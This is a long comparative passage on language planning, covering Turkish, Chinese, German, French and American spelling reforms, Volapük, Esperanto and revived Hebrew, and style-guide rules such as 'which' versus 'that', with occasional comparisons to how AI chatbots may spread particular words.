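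Turkey's literacy rate was 9% in 1924, according to official figures, so most people had no habit of reading the old script to give up. Many of those who could read worked for the state, which could test them on the new one. Members of parliament had another reason to learn it quickly, because the constitution barred anyone who could not read and write Turkish from serving.

The main objection was religious. In 1923 the general chairing an economic congress had refused to consider a motion for Latin letters, saying it would harm the unity of Islam. Others feared that fewer Turks would be able to read the Koran. By 1928 Kemal led a one-party state, and opponents had little chance to organise. Even his prime minister, İsmet, had argued against the change, but Lewis reports that he never used the old letters again afterwards.

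Literacy rose to 65% by 1975 and 82.3% by 1995. Lewis plausibly gives the new alphabet much of the credit, but the government was also building schools throughout this period, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Turkey's new words

In 1932 Kemal founded a language society to replace the thousands of Arabic and Persian words in Turkish. It collected words from dialects and old texts and coined others from Turkish roots. According to Freely, in *Citizens Speak Turkish*, newspapers and radio stations for a time asked the public to replace a dozen or so foreign words a day, which produced 640 new words. The society sent the words it accepted to the education ministry. Lexicographers also began to leave Arabic and Persian words out of dictionaries, as Country Studies describes.

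The vocabulary campaign had the same leader and schools as the alphabet reform but was much slower. In *Türk Yazı Dilinde Dil Devriminin Başlangıcından 1965 Yılı Sonuna Kadar Özleşme Üzerine*, Imer counted words by origin in passages from up to five newspapers.

| Year | Turkish | Arabic | European and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 35% | 51% | 6% |
| 1936 | 48% | 39% | 5% |
| 1946 | 57% | 28% | 7% |
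| 1951 | 51% | 35% | 6% |
| 1956 | 51% | 35.5% | 7.5% |
| 1961 | 56% | 30.5% | 6% |
| 1965 | 60.5% | 26% | 8.5% |

The remaining words were Persian or of mixed origin. Over the 34 years, the odds that a word in a newspaper was Turkish grew by about 3% a year, far more slowly than the Spanish accents of 1911 disappeared. The Turkish figure is an average over the whole vocabulary, including words nobody was trying to replace, so some individual words changed much faster.

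These counts are rough. Imer's passages were only 200 words long, so an estimate from a single passage could easily be off by 7 percentage points. She used the language society's dictionary to decide which words were foreign, although the society had a record of claiming Turkish origins for words that had none. She also clearly supported the reform and called one fall in the number of Arabic words a victory.

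But some changes are too large to be sampling error. In *Cumhuriyet*, a newspaper she followed every year, the share of Turkish words rose from 37.6% in 1934 to 63% in 1935, at the height of the campaign, then fell to 38.6% by 1938. The society had stopped looking for replacements in 1936, when it took up a theory that other languages descended from Turkish, which implied that Arabic words were originally Turkish and didn't need to be removed.

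The 1950s are a better test of how much the campaign depended on the state. The government brought back Ottoman names for ministries and other institutions, and made schoolchildren learn the old term for the General Staff. In newspapers, the share of Turkish words was lower in 1951 and 1956 than in 1946. It recovered after 1960, when a new government told ministries to avoid foreign words that had Turkish equivalents. But in the literary magazine *Varlık*, the share rose from 62.6% in 1951 to 76% in 1960. Imer says most of the magazine's contributors favoured the reform or a moderate version of it. Committed writers apparently kept the reform going while the government tried to undo part of it.

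Turkish reformers could not reliably tell which of their words would succeed. *Tecimer*, their word for "businessman", disappeared, and businessmen still use the Arabic *tüccar*. Dictionary-makers proposed *durum* for "situation" but meant to keep the Arabic *vaziyet* for "position". *Durum*, which people had first used as a joke, replaced *vaziyet* in both senses. Correctly formed words did not always succeed either. *The Turkish Language Reform* mentions two for "feasibility" that hardly anyone uses, while *ilginç* ("interesting"), which breaks the rules of word formation, is common even in speech.

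Lewis calls the Turkish language reform a "catastrophic success". He judges it a success because by the early 1960s young people in Turkey needed a translation of a speech Kemal gave in 1927. He considers it catastrophic because many old words fell out of use without an adequate replacement, so people now search for a precise word and don't find one. He describes a lecturer in 1984 who gave up and started saying each difficult term in Ottoman, new Turkish and French.

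Rona, in *Pure speech and its day of political power*, disagrees that the reform was a catastrophe. She notes that "pure Turkish" lost its official promotion after the military coup of 1980 but has become the language of the younger generation, for whom the reform was simply a success. Both accept that usage changed on a large scale, roughly as the reformers intended. The change also outlasted its official backing, so it counts as steering, though it took about half a century.

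### Two schemes in China

The Chinese government succeeded in simplifying Chinese characters in the 1950s but failed when it tried to go further in 1977. In January 1956 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a scheme of 515 simplified characters and 54 simplified components, which it introduced in stages. Many of these were forms people already used in handwriting. For example, 萬 ("ten thousand") was replaced by 万, which people had been writing for centuries. The government controlled the schools, newspapers and publishers, and about four-fifths of the population could not read when it came to power in 1949.

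Some scholars objected to the scheme. Chen Mengjia, an expert on ancient inscriptions, criticised it in 1957, and officials denounced him as a "rightist" that year. Simplified characters are now standard throughout mainland China.

China's second character simplification scheme, of December 1977, listed 248 characters for immediate use and another 605 for discussion. The *People's Daily* started printing characters from the first list the next day. Many readers found them ugly or confusing, partly because some were known only in certain regions or trades. A group of prominent linguists asked the authorities not to use them in important documents. The newspaper and schoolbooks went back to the earlier forms in 1978, and the State Council formally withdrew the scheme in 1986. People still use a few of its characters informally, such as 旦 for "egg" on market signs.

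The government controlled schools and presses in both 1956 and 1977, so that control wasn't enough for a reform to take hold. By 1977, far more people could read, with adult literacy at about two-thirds in the 1982 census. The new characters were also less familiar than those of 1956, and the scheme came out of the Cultural Revolution, whose policies were losing support. Two schemes are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The government also gave up on the second scheme within months, so nobody knows whether people would have got used to the characters if schools had taught them for ten years.

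Familiar characters and low literacy weren't enough to make an earlier reform succeed either. In 1935 the Nationalist government published 324 simplified characters, mostly taken from existing handwriting, and withdrew them the following February after conservatives in its own ranks objected. Many of the same forms succeeded twenty years later under a government willing to insist on them.

### Germany and France

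In the 1990s, nearly everyone in Germany and France could read, and both countries had a free press and well-known writers who opposed any change to spelling. The main difference between their reforms was that German schools had to teach the new spelling.

In July 1996, Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Liechtenstein agreed to reform German spelling. The best-known change replaced *ß* with *ss* after short vowels, so that *daß* ("that") became *dass*. German education ministers made the new spelling compulsory in schools from August 1998, with a transition period until 2005. The Constitutional Court allowed them to do this without a parliamentary law, but noted that people outside the schools could spell as they liked.

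Hundreds of authors and academics signed petitions against the reform, and polls consistently found a majority opposed. Voters in Schleswig-Holstein rejected it in a 1998 referendum, but the state parliament overturned the result the next year. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading newspaper, tried the new spelling for a year and went back to the old one in 2000. The Springer group, which publishes *Bild*, followed in 2004.

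Ministers then assigned the revision to a new council that included some of the reform's opponents. In 2006 the council reversed some of the least popular changes. For instance, *eislaufen* ("to ice-skate"), which the reform had split into *Eis laufen*, became one word again. The council kept the rule about *ss*, which accounted for more than 90% of the words the reform had changed. The Springer papers adopted the revised spelling in 2006 and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* in 2007. By then children had been learning *dass* for eight years or more, and a newspaper that kept the old spelling would have looked increasingly odd to its younger readers.

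A council set up by the prime minister proposed the French changes, which the government published in December 1990. They remove the circumflex from many words, so that *maître* ("master") becomes *maitre*, and allow *ognon* for *oignon* ("onion"). The Académie française approved them but decided that both spellings would remain acceptable and that usage should determine which prevailed. Schools and publishers didn't have to adopt the changes, and most didn't. In 2008 the education ministry named the revised spelling as the reference for primary schools. When textbook publishers announced in 2016 that they would apply it more widely, people protested online as if the change were new. Most French newspapers and books still use the old forms.

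The German council also tracks which optional spellings people use. The 1996 reform and earlier rules allowed Germanised versions of many foreign words, but writers used some of them so rarely that the council dropped *Ketschup* and *Majonäse* from the official list in 2017, and *Spagetti* and *Jogurt* in 2024. So a new spelling could fail in Germany too when people could keep the old one, although some optional spellings succeeded, such as *Delfin* ("dolphin").

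### English without a ministry

The American lexicographer Noah Webster promoted new spellings through his dictionaries and a school spelling book that sold tens of millions of copies. He had no official powers, but most white Americans could read, and many of them had learned from his book. "Center", "color" and "defense" became standard in the United States, but "tung" for "tongue" and "masheen" for "machine" were never widely adopted.

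Webster backed "center," "color" and "masheen," so his influence doesn't explain why only the first two took hold. English printers had already used those two as variants before he chose them, while "masheen" was unfamiliar and made its writer look uneducated. Webster had much more success promoting existing spellings than introducing his own.

President Theodore Roosevelt had more formal authority and did worse. In August 1906 he ordered the government printer to use 300 simplified spellings in executive-branch documents. A board financed by the industrialist Andrew Carnegie had drawn up the list, which included "thru", "tho" and "kist" for "kissed". About half of the spellings were already common in America. Newspapers mocked the rest, the Supreme Court would not use them, and Roosevelt gave up after the House of Representatives voted 142 to 24 in December to keep to dictionary spelling.

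About nine in ten Americans could read by this time, and they learned to spell from schools and publishers that Roosevelt did not control. People still write "thru" in "drive-thru", but few would use it in formal writing such as a job application.

### Why some reforms succeed

| Reform | Who decided | What they controlled | Who could read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish alphabet, 1928 | Kemal, then parliament | Schools, offices and printing | 9% in 1924 | Complete |
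| Turkish vocabulary, from 1932 | Language society, with state support | Textbooks and official terms | About a fifth in 1935 | Large but partial |
| Chinese characters, 1956 | State Council | Schools, offices and printing | About a fifth in 1949 | Complete on the mainland |
| Chinese characters, 1977 | State Council | Schools, offices and printing | About two-thirds of adults in 1982 | Withdrawn |
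| German spelling, 1996 | Governments and education ministers | Schools and offices | Nearly everyone | Mostly kept after revision |
| French spelling, 1990 | Government council and Académie | Little, since use was optional | Nearly everyone | Little used |
| Webster's spellings | Webster | His own schoolbooks and dictionaries | Most white adults | Familiar forms survived |
| Roosevelt's order, 1906 | President | Executive documents | About nine in ten | Withdrawn |

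State force can make a reform take hold much faster. Russia's Provisional Government ordered schools to teach a simplified spelling in 1917, but newspapers kept the old one. The Bolsheviks then imposed almost the same reform on all publishers, and the old spelling vanished from the Soviet press, though Russian émigrés used it for decades. But a powerful government can also fail, as China's did with its 1977 character simplification, and some of Webster's spellings caught on in the United States without state force.

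Low literacy helps script and spelling reforms take hold because fewer people have to relearn anything and those who can read are easier to reach. But it isn't essential. The Japanese government changed the spelling of its syllabic script to match modern pronunciation in 1946, when most adults could already read.

Even a literate country can change its whole alphabet. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan both decided to replace Cyrillic letters with Latin ones, although almost all their adults could read Cyrillic. Azerbaijan made Latin letters compulsory in August 2001, and newspapers switched. Uzbekistan has repeatedly postponed its deadline, originally set for 2000, and many people there still read and write in Cyrillic. The two cases are consistent with Kemal's worry about the half-column in the old script, but the countries also differed in other ways, such as Azerbaijan's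 closer ties with Turkey.

Across countries, the size of a reform does not predict its success. Turkey's reform was the largest and the quickest to succeed, while the French and American reforms were tiny. Within a single reform, however, small, familiar changes do better than strange ones, as Webster's spellings show.

National feeling can motivate both reform and resistance to it. Webster wanted Americans to have their own spelling, and Turkish reformers wanted to free their language from Arabic and Persian. But French protesters in 2016 and Chinese conservatives in 1936 also saw themselves as defending their national language. National feeling may better explain which foreign words reformers attack. While Arabic words were disappearing from Turkish newspapers, words from European languages remained. By 1997 the language society was sending schools a poster of a Turkish street full of English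 shop signs, with the question "Is this Turkey?"

Compulsory schooling is the explanation that best fits these cases. Governments that kept a new spelling in schools for years succeeded at least partly, while those that never required it there or quickly withdrew it failed. In most countries, the effect of schools is hard to separate from that of publishers because the same government controlled both. In Germany, however, newspapers were free to reject the reform and did, but schools kept teaching it, and the newspapers eventually accepted most of it. An AI company can show its preferred spelling to more people than any school system can, but it can't penalize them for using the old one, as schools can in exams.

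### A biased sample

Well-known reforms are a poor sample for estimating how often reforms succeed. Many proposals to reform English spelling failed so completely that only specialists remember them. Successful reforms are just as easy to overlook once people stop arguing about them. In 1972 Indonesia replaced *tj* with *c* and *dj* with *j*, and few people outside the country have heard of the change.

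Governments also tend to impose only what they think people will accept, so schools may get credit for reforms that were already likely to succeed. In 1988 two German language institutes published draft rules under which "The emperor eats the eel in the boat" would have become *Der keiser isst den al im bot*. The public ridiculed the rules, and the education ministers dropped them. The reform that reached classrooms ten years later therefore left out spellings the public had already rejected.

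Comparing all the changes within one reform avoids part of this problem, because the official list includes both failures and successes. *Dass* and *Spagetti* had the same kind of official approval in the same country, but only *dass* became normal. Such comparisons still leave out ideas that never reached an official list. The cases therefore support the conclusion that a reform with serious backing is more likely to last if schools require it, but they can't be used to estimate a new proposal's chance of success.

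### Writing and speech

The Chinese, German, French and English reforms changed only writing. Germans pronounce *daß* and *dass* the same, which is one reason governments can change spelling without changing how anyone talks.

Turkey's new alphabet had a small effect on speech. Its designers put a circumflex on some vowels to show that the consonant before them is soft, as in *kâtip* ("clerk"), which sounds roughly like "kyatip". Fewer and fewer people write the circumflex, and Lewis expects the softer pronunciation of *kâtip* to disappear too, if the word survives.

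The vocabulary campaign was meant to change speech as well as writing, but Lewis says in *Modern Turkish* that its effect on speech was less drastic. In his book he says that farm labourers, shopkeepers and craftsmen talk much as their grandparents did. Most people met the new words first at school and then in newspapers and on public notices, so those who spent longer in education learned more of them. Builders kept the Arabic-derived *mutahit* for a contractor because that was the word they used at work. Lewis gives no measurements of speech, and his claim about ordinary people may be too strong, since Rona holds that the new vocabulary has become the language of the young.

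The Turkish state also tried to replace Arabic with Turkish in the call to prayer, one of the most public uses of the spoken language. In November 1932 its religious authority told mosques to prepare for the change, and the chief muezzin of a large Istanbul mosque recorded the Turkish version for others to copy. The government later made the Arabic version a criminal offence. When a new government lifted the ban in June 1950, muezzins across the country went back to Arabic almost at once.

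## Planned and revived languages

The inventor of a language starts with more control than any academy or ministry has, because nobody yet speaks it differently. Volapük and Esperanto were invented in the late nineteenth century for international use. In the same period, a movement in Palestine set out to make Hebrew, an ancient written language, a spoken one again. In all three cases, speakers soon began to make decisions the founders had wanted to make. Volapük then collapsed, but much of the original plans for Esperanto and Hebrew has lasted.

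### Volapük

Johann Martin Schleyer, a Catholic priest in Baden, Germany, published Volapük in 1879 and 1880. He took most of its words from English but altered many beyond recognition. *Vol* comes from "world" and *pük* from "speak". By 1889 there were 283 Volapük clubs and 316 textbooks in 25 languages. Supporters claimed nearly a million adherents, but probably far fewer could hold a conversation in it. Only about 200 people attended that year's convention in Paris, the first at which everyone spoke Volapük.

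Schleyer considered Volapük his property. In 1887 a convention in Munich set up an academy to preserve and improve the language, with the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs as director. Kerckhoffs and others wanted reforms, but Schleyer insisted on having the final say. He could withhold his approval, but he couldn't make people keep using forms they disliked, nor could the academy make his followers accept new ones. Schleyer left and founded a rival academy. By 1890 the movement was in disarray. Much of the first academy eventually moved to another language, Idiom Neutral, and many clubs switched to Esperanto.

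Schleyer's claim to ownership may not have been the main cause of Volapük's decline, since the language was also hard to learn and Esperanto offered an easier alternative. About 20 people spoke Volapük in 2000, and a community that small is easy to influence. In 2007 one enthusiast used a computer program to write geographical articles, which took the Volapük Wikipedia from 797 articles to more than 112,000 within months. This Wikipedia is one of the largest works in the language, and modern speakers have taken new words from it, especially place names.

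### Esperanto's fixed core

L. L. Zamenhof, an eye doctor in Warsaw, published Esperanto in 1887 in a forty-page brochure with about 900 word elements. In the English edition of 1889, he wrote that an international language "is the property of society" and that its author "renounces all personal rights in it forever".

Speakers later used this freedom to overrule Zamenhof. In 1894, seven years after publishing Esperanto, he proposed a thorough reform under pressure, some of it financial, from people who wanted changes. Among other things, the reform would have removed the ending *-n*, which marks the object of a verb. A majority voted against any reform, and many of the reformers left (Fiedler and Brosch, 2022, *The history and ideological background of the Esperanto movement*).

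In 1905 nearly 700 speakers met in Boulogne-sur-Mer, France, and made the *Fundamento de Esperanto*, a short book containing a basic grammar, a word list and exercises, permanently binding. Fiedler and Brosch (2022), in *Esperanto and language change*, explain how its rules allow for growth. Anyone may coin a word for something the *Fundamento* cannot express, and the Esperanto Academy can make the word official once everyone accepts it. Speakers should not replace an official word with a synonym. If they do so anyway because the official word is too inconvenient, the Academy may approve the new one, but the old one remains correct forever. The rules are slightly paradoxical, because the Academy approves a replacement only after people use it, but people aren't supposed to use it until it is approved.

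In 1907 a committee of scholars, set up by the French academics Louis Couturat and Léopold Leau to choose an international language, chose Esperanto on condition that its speakers accept changes from an anonymous project called Ido. The speakers could not agree to this, and Ido became a separate language. In 1908 Louis de Beaufront, whom Esperanto's creator, L. L. Zamenhof, had picked to present the language to the committee, said he was Ido's author. Some historians think he was covering for Couturat, who was not allowed to submit a project of his own. The committee included famous linguists, but it had no power over people who were already writing to each other in Esperanto.

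Estimates of the number of Esperanto speakers range from tens of thousands to about two million. Membership of the main international association fell from nearly 44,000 in 1987 to less than 15,000 in 2014, partly because people no longer need a club to find other speakers. If there were two million speakers, fewer than 1% of them would be members, so a much lower figure seems more likely. Even so, Fiedler and Brosch (2022) say in *What is Esperanto?* that, of almost 1,000 planned languages, including mere sketches, only Esperanto has become a fully functioning language with an international community.

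### Does a language escape its designer?

In a work published in 1916, the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure predicted that if Esperanto succeeded, its inventor would lose control of it. He argued that an inventor controls a language "only so long as it is not in circulation". After that, people pass it on through ordinary use, which has nothing to do with the logic of its design.

Esperanto changed, as Saussure predicted. Zamenhof's word for a train was *vagonaro*, literally "a set of wagons". In 1918 an article in the journal *Esperanto* proposed *trajno*, which was shorter and resembled the English and French words. Fiedler and Brosch counted both words in periodicals.

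| Period | *Vagonaro* | *Trajno* | Share of *trajno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1892–1902 | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 1937–1940 | 107 | 49 | 31% |
| 1997–2019 | 40 | 259 | 87% |

Between the last two periods, the odds of *trajno* rose by roughly 4% a year, a little faster than those of Turkish words in Turkey's newspapers, though no government was promoting it. The estimate is rough because the periodicals differ and more than half of the recent uses of *vagonaro* come from two short stories by the same author. In the 1980s, a group of poets in Prague made a more ambitious attempt to expand the vocabulary, arguing that literature needed many more words, but hardly any of the words they introduced have survived.

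Even words in the *Fundamento* have changed their meaning. It translates *ŝati* as "esteem", but people now use it to mean "like". Zamenhof had used *ami* for both liking and loving, as Russian and French speakers do with their verbs. Speakers of other languages found this confusing and began to use *ami* only for love. Lindstedt (2009), in *Esperanto – an East European Contact Language?*, points out that anonymous speakers began such changes and that reference works recorded them afterwards, if at all. Some of the Russian influence on Zamenhof's usage also disappeared after the movement's centre shifted to France.

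Esperanto's basic grammar, however, has hardly changed. Fiedler and Brosch see no apparent systematic differences between texts from 1890, 1950 and 2010, and they conclude that control has not been lost. English has also been stable enough that prose from 1890 is easy to read today, but Esperanto was under more pressure to change because nearly all its speakers bring habits from another language.

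It is also doubtful that anyone has controlled how Esperanto develops. The Academy usually watches a new form for decades before approving it. Fiedler and Brosch attribute Esperanto's stability less to obedience to Zamenhof's rules than to a reluctance to accept big changes. Speakers know the history of Ido and see reform as a threat. The disputes of 1894 and 1908 also drove out many of the people who most wanted reform, so those who remained were probably more conservative than the original group. Saussure was therefore right that the designer would lose control, but most of the design survived because speakers wanted to keep it.

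### Children who grow up with Esperanto

Some couples who meet through Esperanto raise their children in it. Lindstedt estimates that it has about a thousand native speakers, all of whom also speak at least one other language. Most adults learn Esperanto from books, so these children are a test of what happens to the design when people learn it mainly from conversation.

Bergen, in *Nativization processes in L1 Esperanto* (2001), recorded eight native speakers aged 6 to 14 at a children's meeting in France. Each talked for about fifteen minutes and told a story from pictures. Together they used the *-n* ending in only about half of the places where the grammar requires it, and they never used the compound tenses. One girl, who also spoke French, used *-n* only in the greeting *saluton* ("hello"), although her mother made just two mistakes with it in fifteen minutes.

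The children usually put the object after the verb, so listeners could understand them without the ending. Those who also spoke Russian or Slovak, which mark objects with endings, followed the rule most closely. This fits Griffiths and Kalish's result that what learners bring to a language can matter more than what they hear. But the study covered only eight children, and *Esperanto as a family language* (Fiedler and Brosch, 2022) notes that Lindstedt has criticised the study for mistakes about Esperanto's suffixes.

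The habits of children raised speaking Esperanto have had little effect on how others speak it. About half of native speakers give up the language once they are old enough to choose, usually as teenagers, and those who continue have no special authority. An English author might ask a native speaker to check a text, but Esperanto authors look for an experienced speaker, native or not. New adult learners therefore learn much the same grammar as the previous generation did. In the equations of Thejaswi and colleagues, this resembles holding every new model to a fixed target instead of letting it learn from public usage.

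### Hebrew as a spoken language

Hebrew had been nobody's mother tongue for some 1,700 years, but Jews still read it, wrote it and prayed in it. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who moved to Jerusalem in 1881, wanted it to become the everyday language of the Jews in Palestine. He had much less freedom than Zamenhof to design the grammar, because it already existed in texts that many Jews knew. But he ran a newspaper, compiled a large dictionary and raised his son in Hebrew. In 1890 he and several others founded a committee to choose words for modern things and settle pronunciation.

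Schools spread spoken Hebrew beyond Ben-Yehuda's family. Nissim Behar, a headmaster in Jerusalem, taught it by speaking only Hebrew in class instead of translating, and schools in Jewish farming villages adopted the method. Teachers often had to make up words as they taught, and children in different villages learned different ones. The teachers' union helped revive the lapsed committee in the early 1900s.

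Immigration gave people a reason to use Hebrew outside class. Newcomers spoke Yiddish, Russian, Arabic and many other languages, and Hebrew was the one most of them had at least studied. In a census taken during the First World War, about 40% of Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their main language. Social pressure also played a part. In the 1920s, students in Tel Aviv campaigned against speaking other languages in public under the slogan "Hebrew, speak Hebrew!"

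Once children spoke Hebrew with each other, neither Ben-Yehuda nor the committee could control how it sounded. The planners wanted to keep the throat consonants that Jews from Arabic-speaking countries pronounced, but most Israelis have merged them with easier sounds. Speakers also changed everyday grammar in ways nobody planned. Hebrew has separate masculine and feminine numerals, but many people use the feminine ones with masculine nouns too. Many also add *et*, the word that marks a definite object, after the phrase for "I have", although grammarians treat the thing possessed as the subject.

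Linguists disagree about how much of the old language remains in modern Hebrew. Bergen cites Kees Versteegh's view that Hebrew underwent only minor changes when children began to learn it as a native language. Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that the language Israelis speak is a hybrid of Hebrew and Yiddish. The disagreement is partly about which features matter most. Israelis still form verbs from ancient roots and patterns, but the immigrants' languages strongly influenced their sounds, idioms and sentence structure.

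### Official Hebrew words

The Academy of the Hebrew Language, which replaced the committee in 1953, was issuing about 2,000 new words a year by 2010, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hebrew*. Many are technical terms that the general public never encounters, so a success rate for all of them would be weak evidence about everyday speech.

The only overall figure for how many proposed Hebrew words caught on is second-hand. In *Re: Coinages*, a message to a mailing list about dictionaries, Troike (2007) recalled hearing from Robert Cooper about a study of a Hebrew dictionary from around 1924. Only about 40% of the words the dictionary proposed were in use in the 1970s. Troike did not know whether the dictionary was general or technical, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the proposed words failed even at a time of great enthusiasm for Hebrew.

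*How English Words Get Entrenched in Israeli Speech* (Philologos, 2016) compares a Hebrew word that replaced an English loanword with one that had not. In the 1960s, *maḥshev*, from verbs meaning "think" and "calculate", replaced *kompyuter*. Speakers could then form related words by the usual rules, such as *miḥshuv* ("computerization"). The Academy of the Hebrew Language later proposed *biyush* for public shaming online. It comes from an existing verb, and speakers can form related words from it just as easily, but in 2016 nearly everyone still said *sheyming*.

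Philologos considers *biyush* the better word because Hebrew speakers can't inflect *sheyming*. That may be true of *sheyming*, but borrowed words can also produce new forms, as *telefon* did with the verb *tilfen* ("to phone"). *Biyush* also failed to catch on even though it fits Hebrew grammar. Philologos's other explanations are more convincing. People had been saying *sheyming* for years, and the Israeli media, which once would have adopted an official word, preferred the English one. The Academy's methods make it harder to introduce a word before an English one spreads. JNS's *Israel's official Hebrew language authority coined 'shadow state'* reports that approval can take months or years because the Academy prioritizes precision and clarity.

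### Learners and users

Schleyer and Zamenhof had to persuade people to learn a language that hardly anyone spoke. AI companies already have users, who encounter the model's wording while getting help with other things. A developer can therefore reach many more people than Zamenhof did without convincing any of them that its wording is better.

Tonkin's *Introduction* cites Richard Wood's description of Esperanto as a language that people mostly learn by conscious decision. These learners want to get it right. When Fiedler and Brosch looked at 100 random questions on an Esperanto advice site, 51 were about the basic rules, and only 7 were about matters such as word origins or possible reforms. People who pick up "delve" from a chatbot have made no such decision and have not agreed to follow anyone's rules. If someone tells them it sounds like a machine, they can go back to "explore" and still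 be understood.

A chatbot's users also already have words for most of what they want to say, so its developer, unlike the inventor of a language, must compete with existing habits. Hebrew teachers faced no such competition when they named objects for children who had no other Hebrew word for them, but the Academy faced it by the time it proposed *biyush*.

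## Style guides, dictionaries and writing software

Publishers, dictionary-makers and software companies influence text that people are writing anyway, in a language they already know. They are the closest precedents for AI developers because they are informal authorities, like the American dictionaries that Amato and colleagues studied. They have had the most effect where an editor or a program can replace one word at a time, but even there they seem mostly to have sped up changes that had already begun.

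### "Which" and "that"

In "the house which Jack built", the last three words identify the house. Linguists call this a restrictive clause, and English writers long used either "which" or "that" to begin one. In 1926 the British lexicographer H. W. Fowler suggested keeping "that" for restrictive clauses and "which" for clauses that only add information, as in "my car, which is black". He did not expect much to come of it, because he thought grammarians had little influence on usage. The American writer E. B. White was firmer in his 1959 revision of *The Elements of Style*, a short handbook that has sold millions of copies, where he told careful writers to "go which-hunting".

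In *Which-hunting and the hegemony of style guides* (2015), Lars Hinrichs, Benedikt Szmrecsanyi and Axel Bohmann examined 16,868 restrictive clauses in which the writer could have used either "which" or "that". The clauses came from four corpora of published American and British writing from 1961 and from 1991 or 1992, each with about a million words. Over those thirty years, writers moved sharply from "which" to "that".

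Americans moved away from "which" much faster than British writers did. Bohmann and Schultz (2011), in *Sacred That and Wicked Which*, had analysed the same corpora and found that by 1991 "which" was the rarest choice in American texts, rarer even than leaving out the linking word, as in "the house Jack built". Style advice could explain the difference, because American universities commonly require first-year students to take a writing course with a handbook, and British universities generally don't.

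Other evidence for the influence of style guides is harder to interpret. Texts with more "that" also had fewer passive verbs, as the guides advise, but they ended more clauses with a preposition, which traditional guides forbid. "That", active verbs and final prepositions are all relatively informal, so writers who wanted to sound less stiff would have produced the same pattern. The published study's abstract, which a reader quotes under Language Log's *Which-hunting*, reports that use of "that" went with avoiding the passive but not with following other prescriptive rules. *Which-hunting and the Standard English relative clause*, an earlier conference abstract by Hinrichs and Szmrecsanyi, had reported growing agreement with the other rules too.

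The change also started well before White's handbook. Language Log's *A quantitative history of which-hunting* (2012) discusses a count of phrases in which "that" or "which" stands between a noun and a verb. The two words were about equally common until the 1920s, when "which" began to fall. The linguist Mark Liberman thought he could see the decline speed up around 1959. The count is rough, because it includes phrases such as "the idea that", and relative clauses were becoming less common in general. Fowler may also have helped to start the change, since he was writing at about the time it began.

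Judging by the British texts, "that" would probably have gained ground even with less pressure from handbooks. Style advice may explain part of the extra change in American texts, but how much is uncertain because American writing may also have become informal faster.

Other advice about usage has failed. Bohmann and Schultz cite research showing that critics could not stop British writers from using "hopefully" to mean "I hope", and that eighteenth-century grammarians only briefly slowed the decline of the subjunctive. Hinrichs and colleagues conclude that prescriptive rules work best when they recommend the less formal option. Their conclusion seems plausible, but the choice between "that" and "which" is only one case.

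### Changes that editors make

All four corpora consist of published writing, so the words in them are partly the choices of copy editors. Suppose writers use "that" in a share *u* of restrictive clauses, and editors change a share *e* of the remaining "which"es:

printed share of "that" = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *e*

If writers use "that" and "which" equally often and editors change 60% of the "which"es to "that", readers see "that" 80% of the time. A researcher who compared this text with older, unedited text would find a large change in usage, even though no writer had changed their habits.

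The 60% figure comes from *How Copy Editors Are Killing Restrictive "Which"*, a Visual Thesaurus article in which Jonathon Owen, a copy editor with a degree in linguistics, compared manuscripts before and after editing. In just under 35,000 words, the writers had used "that" 106 times and "which" 20 times where either was possible. Editors changed 12 of the 20 to "that", raising its share from 84% to 94% in a single round. With only 20 cases, the true editing rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

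These authors already preferred "that" before an editor saw their work, so editing doesn't explain everything. They may have learned the preference from a teacher, from software or from reading edited prose. Without similar manuscripts from 1961, we can't tell how much writers' own habits changed. Owen also wrote in a comment on Language Log that the rule's supporters increasingly cite corpora to justify it, although those corpora contain the corrections of editors who were enforcing it.

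Pillière (2018), in *Imposing a Norm*, asked 181 professional copy editors whether they preferred "that" or "which" in a sentence from Zadie Smith's novel *White Teeth* about the scooter a man polished twice a day. Among the Americans, 62% chose "that". Among the editors from the British Isles, 38% chose it and another 38% had no preference. The sentence wasn't an ideal test because the man presumably owned one scooter, so the "which" version needed a comma, and some editors objected to it for that reason.

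Some of the Americans enforced the rule without believing in it. One saw nothing wrong with the British practice but followed the norm "to avoid the accusation that I'm ignorant of it". Another said they didn't care personally, but that the main American style guides preferred the distinction.

Pillière's survey also found traces of *The Elements of Style* in the editors' reasoning. About three-quarters of them preferred a sentence without "there are", mostly because it was shorter. But eleven explained their views in terms of active and passive verbs, although "there are" isn't passive. Pillière connects this mistake with a confusing passage in the handbook, which 44% of the American editors used.

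The rule took decades to become this strong. In 1977 a group of university presses published a record of how five of them had edited the same manuscript. Of the four American presses, two replaced "which" with "that" and two mostly kept it.

### "Ms.", "they" and "hen"

While Fowler wanted clearer sentences, other reformers have wanted to change wording because they objected to the social norm behind it. The American linguist Anne Curzan calls this politically responsive prescriptivism in her book *Fixing English* (2014).

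A Massachusetts newspaper suggested "Ms." in 1901 as a title for a woman who might or might not be married. Hardly anyone took it up until the 1960s, when a civil rights worker, Sheila Michaels, began to promote it. She objected to a title that defined her by her relationship to a man. Gloria Steinem and other feminists then named a magazine after it, which first appeared in December 1971. The US government's printing office and a school dictionary accepted the title in 1972.

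*The New York Times* refused to use "Ms." until June 1986. In 1984 this meant it had to call a vice-presidential candidate "Mrs. Ferraro", though she had kept her own surname and her husband was called Zaccaro. When the editors adopted "Ms.", they explained that it had become part of the language, so by their own account they were following usage. Attitudes changed more slowly. In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist Kenneth Dion found that people judged a woman who preferred "Ms." to be more assertive and ambitious than others, but less warm.

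The campaign against using "he" for an unspecified person had an advantage because people already used an alternative. English speakers have used "they" this way since the fourteenth century, as in "someone left their umbrella". From the eighteenth century, grammarians taught "he" instead. Feminists attacked that rule in the 1970s, and publishers such as McGraw-Hill issued guidelines against it. Robert Cooper, a scholar of language planning, counted "he", "man" and similar words for people of either sex in American newspapers and magazines. Their frequency fell from 12.3 per 5,000 words in 1971 to 4.3 in 1979.

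Editors could have produced much of that fall on their own. Anne Pauwels found better evidence by comparing unscripted public speech in Australia before the campaign with recordings from the 1990s. By then, speakers had largely stopped using "he" for an unspecified person and usually said "they" instead. Style guides were less consistent. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, which most American book publishers follow, recommended singular "they" in 1993 and withdrew the recommendation in its next edition, ten years later.

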